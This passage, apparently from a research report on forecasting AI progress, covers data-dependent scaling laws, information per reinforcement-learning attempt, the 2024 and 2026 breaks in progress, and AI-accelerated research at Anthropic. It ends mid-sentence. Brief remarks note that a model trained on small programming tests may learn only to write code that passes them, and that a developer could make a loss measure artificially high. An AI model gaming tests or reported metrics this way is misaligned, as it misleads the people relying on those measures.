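Later researchers have tried to explain the differences. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) linked them to how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derived the exponent for data from two properties of a text.

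The first property is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. For tokens *n* apart, it falls as *n*^(−*β*). A model can only use this correlation if it stands out from random noise, which falls as *P*^(−1/2) in a training set of *P* tokens. So the distance over which the model can use earlier tokens grows as *P*^(1/(2*β*)). The second property is how much those earlier tokens help. If the model uses the previous *n* tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as *n*^(−*γ*) as *n* increases. Together, these two properties imply that the reducible loss falls as *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

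For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-generated stories, *γ* was 0.325 and *β* was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the results of training small models. Ten times the data would cut the reducible loss by 35% for the stories and 28% for Wikipedia.

This does not forecast the rate of improvement entirely in advance, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to train models to measure *γ*. Their tests also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000 at once.

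Results for computer code also suggest that data affects the exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on seven programming languages, one language per model. Python had the largest exponents, so it gained most from bigger models and more data. Rust's exponents were notably smaller. Adding a second language could also lower the loss. A model trained on Java and C# reached 0.718 on Java, compared with 0.903 for a model that saw the same Java data twice.

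Researchers disagree about whether code needs more training data than ordinary text, relative to model size. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that it does, while *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* cites a 2022 result that slightly favors the opposite conclusion.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that for current language models, the reducible loss from limited training falls roughly as 1/*D*^(1/3), where *D* is the amount of data, whatever the details of that data. They attribute this exponent of one third to the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. In their account, better data changes only the coefficient, the constant in front of the power law. They refitted published results from three families of language models and found good agreement. For one of these families, Chinchilla, two earlier estimates of the exponent were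 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of one third.

The disagreement affects forecasts. If Liu and Gore are right, a switch to better data lowers the loss once, and progress then continues at the old rate. The one-off gain could still be large. With an exponent of one third, halving the coefficient lowers the loss as much as training on eight times the data. If better data does change the exponent, its advantage keeps growing as developers scale up.

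Liu and Gore call their idea a hypothesis that needs more verification, and they refit only language models, so they did not test it on images or video. They expect the law to hold only for large, well-trained models, which may be why Cagnetta and colleagues found exponents far below one third in small models.

The design of the network also affects how much data of each type a model needs. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models on text and visual data together. In ordinary networks, vision needed much more data than language. The gap narrowed in mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each token. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) treats the types of data as contributing to progress at different exchange rates, and adds a penalty for competition between them. Exchange rates are probably the more useful idea for forecasters because developers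 now train on mixtures, but they have to be measured again whenever the mixture or the network changes.

### How much one example can teach

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining. For automatically checked attempts there is a simpler question, which is how much information the model gets from each one. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

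A pass/fail result carries the most information on average, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures in 100 attempts carries only about 0.01. The average is just as low for tasks that the model nearly always completes, where failures are the rare, informative results. Developers therefore need problems of medium difficulty, and they have to keep replacing them as the model improves.

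Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model receives per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a token of text carries up to 16 bits for a model that knows nothing, but about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can already guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it has succeeded, which gives it at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For a long software task it may write a million tokens, so it receives millions of times less information per token than in pretraining.

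Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' reasoning and programming. Ord thinks this is because it teaches a few things in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. The gains were most impressive in mathematics and software, the areas developers chose to train on. He expects fewer surprises than with GPT-3 and GPT-4, in which users kept finding abilities that nobody had planned.

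There are several objections to this argument, some of which Ord raises himself. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and models may fall further short of them in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. Developers can also award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. The result of an attempt nearly always bears on the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment may contain plenty of useless information.

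Another answer to Ord is that he measures information per unit of compute, which matters less to a developer short of data. Epoch AI points out that this kind of training effectively uses compute to produce data. If good text is scarce and chips are plentiful, an inefficient method may still be the best available.

Ord's prediction about breadth has held up fairly well so far. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026) judges that what models learn through reinforcement learning still carries over to other tasks only to a limited extent. This judgement is informal, and developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to check it properly. But it gives forecasters a reason to be careful when a model improves sharply at mathematics after training on mathematics problems with checked answers, because that is weak evidence of a coming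 jump in law.

### The stock of human text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when web text will run out by comparing the amount of public human text with the amount that developers use. In a 2024 update, they estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

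Two adjustments roughly cancel out. Much of the web is junk, and they thought developers could use only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without noticeably harming the model. But a model can train on the same text several times, which they counted as worth up to five times the data. The result was an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. A fortyfold increase at that rate takes

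log 40 / log 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years,

which leads to 2028, the median date in the forecast. The full range was 2026 to 2032. The date could come slightly earlier if developers train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run.

Because the use of text grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock has little effect on the date it runs out. Twice as much text would last only about ten months longer. The growth rate matters more, and it is also the number that a change of regime is most likely to alter.

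In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI still estimated the stock of public human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and thought developers might use it all before 2030. But it expected training to continue. Images, audio and video might increase the supply tenfold or more, if models can learn enough useful things from them. Synthetic data was another source, and OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year. The shift towards reasoning training might also slow the growth in demand for human text.

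Progress has continued into the forecast period. Forethought reports that limits on data quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace.

Pretraining itself could keep improving without much new text if Liu and Gore are right that the loss falls with the number of training steps, and that new text matters mainly because each step normally uses some. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, a developer could keep training on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues also assumed some repetition, but with diminishing returns. Either way, the date when text runs out is a poor guide to when progress will slow, and is more useful as a warning that developers will look for other data.

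### Is data the bottleneck?

Estimates of software progress are one reason to think that data matters more than forecasters usually assume. Software progress, which many people call algorithmic progress, is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. In the Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. At ten times a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold improvement, which seems too large to come from model design alone because the two models' designs are not that different.

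The newsletter considers researcher Beren Millidge's view that most of the gain came from better data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text focused on the tasks they want models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data and training environments. Developers clearly value data, but their spending doesn't measure how much of the progress came from better data.

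The rival explanation is that a few design changes help more as models grow. The newsletter describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. Extending this trend to the size of recent models gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. However, that calculation extrapolates the results across five orders of magnitude, and the experiment did not measure the effect of better data.

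Epoch AI concludes in its newsletter that both explanations are probably important. It adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that need scale. Training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time, would be a cleaner test. If Millidge is right, anyone who extends the trend in algorithmic progress is partly assuming that developers will keep finding better data.

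Forethought asks whether they will, and distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers may need more data of the same kind (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills missing from the data (coverage). For example, a model's training data might include thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

It predicts that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it. Its main concern is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, without needing many more chips. So far, developers have improved data quality largely by drawing on what human experts know. To surpass the best experts, AI would have to construct better examples itself, because there would be none to copy. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials and programs from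 which models learned the current ones.

Forethought argues that progress could still accelerate, because these handicaps would be about the same at every step. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the first advance were not delayed, but the second took twice as long as it otherwise would and the third four times as long, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.

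For the rest of the economy, Forethought relies on AI researchers inventing a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. A thousand people in a job could then supply about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. The human brain shows that such learning is possible, but Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will achieve it, and lists several other routes. It also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the first stage, the automation of AI research.

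Besiroglu and colleagues focus more on that earlier period. They work at Mechanize, which builds and sells training environments, so they have a financial interest in claiming that good environments are the bottleneck. They argue that models now do basic tasks well but perform poorly on long, open-ended work. A model trained on small programming tests may learn to write code that passes them, but an infrastructure engineer also has to keep a system secure, cope with failures and foresee where it will become overloaded. They say that full-time specialists have to spend months building realistic environments and deciding what to reward to teach these skills. Deciding what to reward is even harder for legal work, because no simple script can score an argument.

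The developers' spending suggests that Mechanize is right about the demand. Whether environments will hold back progress depends on how far the training carries over to other jobs. If a model that has learned to run one company's servers can soon learn to manage a warehouse, developers may need relatively few environments. Otherwise they will have to build them job by job, and the order they build them in will be a good guide to which jobs AI learns first. The best evidence that training carries over would be improvement at tasks for which nobody had built an environment, but forecasters could recognise it only if they knew what the developers had trained on.

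## Whether a change in training data comes before a change in pace

If the data regime is a leading indicator, changes in what models learn from should come before changes in the pace of progress. The best test case is 2024, when developers began to train language models heavily on problems with automatically checked answers. The first widely known result was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers), released in preview that September. If the new data mattered, there should be a structural break, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress, around that time.

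### The break of 2024

The most thorough search for a break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which covers four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time (on a logarithmic scale);
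- an index made from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

For the mathematics index, the researchers had to compare models that had taken different tests. They used a formula much like the one for chess ratings, in which the probability that a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

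1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, so that reasoning models could start at a higher level, improve at a different rate, or both. A third allowed a single bend, placed wherever it best fit the data. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

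A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error over the next six months. Then they added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. They also tried four versions of the data, because a busier release schedule can look like faster progress.

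On the first three measures, the two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their trend was also two to three times as steep. The jump and the steeper trend affect a forecast very differently. If an index had been rising by 8 points a year, a jump of 8 points would bring every later level forward by one year, while a trend 2.5 times as steep would add another 12 points every year for as long as it lasted. Several of the upward curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

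A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best, with no acceleration. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. One would expect this pattern if the new data caused the acceleration. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

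The order of events is harder to establish. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a February 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, dates the faster growth of the ECI to early 2024, several months before o1. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, dates it to the middle or later part of that year. These dates are about as far apart as any lead time the marker could have had. If the earlier date is right, someone watching public releases would have seen the data regime change only after the pace had changed.

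Developers may have trained on checked problems before they released anything called a reasoning model, but nobody could have fitted a separate trend line for reasoning models until several were out. Epoch AI's split therefore describes the break well in hindsight, but it could not have been used to predict it.

### Three changes at once

Epoch AI does not attribute the break to training data alone. Within the same few months, developers gave models more computing power for answering, used more reinforcement learning in post-training, and released models that write out their reasoning. These changes depend on one another. Writing out reasoning is one way to use more computing power, since a model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers uses far more than one that answers at once. Reinforcement learning makes the extra computing power useful because it rewards chains of steps that end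 in a correct answer.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Better pretraining cannot explain most of that gap, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. But o3 also spends longer on each answer, which could also explain part of the gap. Separating the two causes would require giving GPT-4o the same computing budget per answer as o3, and then training two copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

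WeirdML may offer weak evidence that the training, rather than longer thinking alone, caused the break. Reasoning models can think for longer on its problems too, yet progress there did not speed up. However, the strict limit on attempts may have reduced the benefit of thinking longer.

A forecaster who misidentifies the cause of the fast trend will misjudge when it ends, because each source of progress runs out for a different reason. Longer answers cost money every time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning is a one-time cost, but it cannot take up more than the whole training budget.

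### Capability can bring on the new regime

There is also a problem of reverse causation. A model learns from checked attempts only if some of them succeed, because a long run of failures gives it almost nothing to imitate or reinforce. Suppose a developer lets a model try each problem 64 times. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^64, where *p* is the success rate on a single attempt:

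| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

At the lowest success rate, the developer makes 64 attempts at each problem and gets no successful example from more than 99% of the problems. If better pretraining raises the success rate to 1%, nearly half of the problems become usable. A method that looked hopeless a year earlier now works, so the developer has a reason to switch to it. In this case the gain in capability comes before the change of regime.

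*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) likewise describes pretraining as the foundation for later progress through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI apparently had a good enough base model long before it had a reinforcement learning method that could start the new regime. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year and a half before o1, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

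Reverse causation makes the marker look better than it is. Developers build checked problems for tasks at which models have begun to succeed, and performance on those tasks might have improved quickly anyway. A forecaster who compares them with tasks that received no such training will credit the training with some progress that was already under way. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is less prone to this error because the starting points were similar.

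It also suggests an earlier marker. Before a developer can usefully train on checked attempts, observers can see the base model go from never solving a kind of problem to solving it once in a hundred tries. Outsiders can run this test on any model they can sample repeatedly, without knowing its training data.

### A forecast of a slowdown

Data regimes should also help predict when fast progress will end. *METR Time Horizons* made such a prediction in February 2026. METR's time horizon had at first doubled about every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. For recent models, the post estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 and a return to the old rate in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the computing budget.

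In a made-up example, a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. If the developer multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 30 each year, its share rises to 7.5% after one year and 56% after two. In the third year it can grow only about sevenfold, even if it takes all the compute. After that it can grow only fourfold a year, as fast as the total, so any progress that came from its growing share has to stop.

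On this view, the fast period raises capability permanently, but progress then returns to its earlier pace. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make the time horizon about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months, a gain equal to about two extra years of progress at the old rate.

There was some evidence for a slowdown even then. One reader of the post pointed out that if a model had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the trend had steepened as reinforcement learning grew and then seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3. Another reader reported that some METR staff suspected the most recent 50% estimates were too high because of measurement noise.

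Later data do not show the predicted slowdown in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR also compared growth in scores on a version of the ECI since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, which was already fast. Across all developers, scores grew 1.4 times as fast in the later period, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The forecast was about time horizons, not this index, and 2027 is still to come, but a clear slowdown should have begun to appear in both measures.

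The forecast's premise may still have been sound. dprkay (2026) judges in *dprkay's Shortform* that reinforcement learning now uses so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. The forecast was wrong partly because it was based on the limits of one source of progress while others were growing. Its author mentioned that AI might speed up research inside the companies, but considered a slowdown more likely. Few outsiders expected pretraining to start improving much faster as well.

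### Pretraining speeds up

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the models' log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

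According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the values for the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under a year at the later one. If the loss follows a power law and compute grows steadily, the loss should fall by less each year, so this acceleration is the opposite of what is usually expected.

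Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the factor of seven as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger. Mowshowitz adds that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI concedes the test text was small.

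The break could also have a cause other than new data. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied its accumulated improvements together and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit before. The dates fit well, and the explanation would also explain why the loss had been so flat beforehand. It also implies that the fast rate will not last, because a developer can apply a backlog of improvements only once.

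The evidence about data is better for the longer run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. This comes close to the clean test needed in the dispute over algorithmic progress. At their largest scale, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

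The two factors multiply to 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, far below Epoch AI's best guess of ten a year for software progress. Some of the difference may come from improvements that help only large models, and some from private data. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ calculations per model, very little by current standards, and warn that data quality may matter less for larger models. They did not study synthetic data, which developers now use widely. Their result makes data a plausible cause of the 2026 break but does not show that data caused it.

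Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, but that neither of two capability indices, the ECI and METR's own, has yet begun to rise faster. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers tentatively attributed this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from such improvements before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, with no visible change in the overall pace.

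How much progress does the loss miss? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated it for 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the equation

ECI score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date.

The last coefficient, *c*, measures how much scores rise each year among models whose base versions predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so about 52% of the pace remained when the loss stayed the same (95% interval 35% to 75%). Measuring the loss on web text instead of code hardly changed the result, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures reflect only a greater emphasis on code. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

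A forecaster would have needed to track reinforcement learning to catch the break of 2024, and loss to catch the change in pretraining. Even together, these two markers don't show which abilities will arrive next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, which a developer at 0.76 would reach in about five or six months at the rate since February. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

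### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A third possible cause of faster progress is the use of AI in AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

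The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If that guess is right and the pace doubled, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without such help.

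nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation. In this account, the 2024 break in the overall ECI trend was really a break in OpenAI's own trend, which became the industry's trend because OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once. Anthropic's break could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later, with no need for AI researchers to explain it.

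This would make the data regime a more useful marker, since one company's experience would predict another's. But Anthropic had offered a model with written-out reasoning since February 2025, more than half a year before its break. If reinforcement learning caused both breaks, the scale of the training must matter more than when it began. METR itself thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

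dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Mythos, a family of larger Anthropic models, arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A better model cannot speed up research immediately, because people need time to learn to use it and the next model takes time to train. With a ten-week delay, the later trend was 1.69 times as steep as the earlier one. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to post-training. Such delays would give outsiders some warning if they knew when a company had begun to use its new model.

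### Markers that outsiders cannot see

Companies often have the most reason to hide the most informative markers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up competitors. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also includes one Anthropic researcher's favourite explanation for the acceleration, which the public version describes only as a factor other than AI.

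Unreleased models create a similar gap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that internal models raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In his view, they also rule out a single jump with Mythos and otherwise little change in pace, a reading that the public models alone would allow.

Public summaries can also be less precise about a marker than the company's own measurements. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*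 (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Even when a company publishes its figures, they may come too late to warn outsiders. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and Pachocki published the figures on 22 November, about nine months later. That disclosure could warn outsiders only if the change in loss came more than nine months before the change in capability. Insiders could have started to prepare in the spring. Brockman had spoken publicly about Spud by then, but he gave no numbers from which outsiders could estimate a change of this size.

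More companies may now disclose their loss. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The companies used different test texts, so nobody can compare their loss levels directly. Independent researchers could produce comparable levels by running the same test on every model, as Ivanov did, but only if they can obtain the base models' probabilities.

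Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits for the loss and to pass each one only after they improve at understanding and monitoring their models. Such limits could make the loss a less reliable marker. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. A developer could also make the loss artificially high. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

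## Task type: which kinds of task AI masters first

Outsiders rarely know what data a developer has trained on, but anyone can examine a task. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed rules for predicting from a task's description whether machines will master it early or late. These rules put tasks in order but don't give dates. A good rule also includes a reason why the order should hold, so that forecasters can judge when to stop trusting it.

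### Evolution, routine and machine learning

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could do well at draughts and on intelligence tests but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, which became known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution had refined sight and movement for about a billion years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. Because abstract thought is so new, people find it hard and engineers have less to catch up with. Erdil's argument about where humans have the smallest advantage in learning algorithms derives from Moravec's.

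Moravec's argument implies that machines would match adults at reasoning before they matched children at seeing, which was true of chess but not of image recognition. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, compared with an estimated 5.1% for a person. At the time, no program could reliably solve unfamiliar word problems from a school mathematics book. A collection of more than a million labelled photographs had made up for much of the advantage that evolution gave people in seeing. Robots have no comparable collection of movements to learn from, and their progress has been closer to what Moravec expected.

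In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) instead classified tasks by whether they follow rules that a programmer could write down. They called record-keeping routine because it follows such rules. Driving a truck, diagnosing a patient and drafting a legal argument are non-routine, because people who can do these things cannot fully explain how. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and mostly assist them in non-routine mental ones. As predicted, American labour moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, and it moved fastest in the industries that computerised fastest.

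The rule depended on conventional programming, in which programmers had to write everything down. It stopped working once they no longer had to, although the tasks themselves had not changed. Language models now draft legal arguments, and driverless taxis carry passengers. Frey and Osborne's estimates of which jobs computers could take over failed for the same reason.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, drew up a new list for systems that learn from examples. It has eight criteria, and they have aged very differently:

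| A task suits machine learning if it... | How the criterion has fared |
|---|---|
| turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Weakened: chatbots accept almost any request |
| has large digital datasets of such pairs, or lets people create them | Held, though web text supplies the pairs without labellers |
| gives clear feedback, with definable goals and measures | Held |
| needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on broad knowledge or common sense | Failed |
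| needs no detailed explanation of the decision | Weakened: models explain themselves, though not always accurately |
| tolerates error and needs no provably correct answer | Failed in mathematics, held in much other work |
| does not change quickly | Mostly held |
| needs no special dexterity or mobility | Mostly held |

The riskiest predictions came from the criteria about reasoning and provable correctness. Together, they imply that research mathematics should be among the last kinds of mental work to suit machine learning, but it was among the first. The need for a provably correct answer turned out to help, because a program that checks proofs supplies the clear feedback that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also asked for.

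### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that feedback determines which tasks AI masters first. His law states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He concludes that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

A quick, reliable check lets a developer adjust the model more often and base each adjustment on more information. In reinforcement learning, anyone who can check an answer can also reward it, so a check is most of what a developer needs to build a training environment. Wei thinks speed of iteration also explains why AI has advanced so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

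How well AI can be trained on a task depends on how easy the task is to check, regardless of how much work it takes to do. Many tasks, such as sudoku, take far less work to check than to do. A website like Instagram took a team of engineers years to build, but any user can see whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as long as adding them, though the task has always been trivial for computers.

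Wei divides verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed, so that a check takes a few seconds;
- scalability, so that many checks can run at once;
- low noise, so that the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution;
- continuous reward, so that it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Scalability more or less requires low cost, though the list doesn't include it. A million checks at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, which even a rich developer would hesitate to spend.

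As a worked example, take three tasks. One is a geometry problem that Wei mentions, which is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's system AlphaEvolve has worked on problems like this by proposing solutions, scoring them and improving the best. Another task is to find a diet that prevents heart disease, and the last is to design a test of AI models that researchers would want to use. In these rough scores, 2 means that the task has the property, 1 that it partly does, and 0 that it hardly does at all:

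| Property | Packing hexagons | Finding a diet | Designing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scalability | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Low noise | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous reward | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The totals are misleading, because the diet scores higher than the test design but would be much harder to train on. If checking an answer to the hexagon task takes five seconds and a developer runs 1,000 checks at a time, the developer gets 6.3 billion results a year. Ten experts who each work 2,000 hours a year and spend an hour on each test design would produce 20,000. Twenty five-year dietary trials run in parallel would average four a year. A single very low score can rule out training, so a forecaster should look at a task's lowest score before its total.

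Noise does most harm where a model is weakest. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good solutions and 10% of bad ones. If half of a model's attempts are good, then 90% of the accepted attempts are good. If only 1% are good, the share falls to

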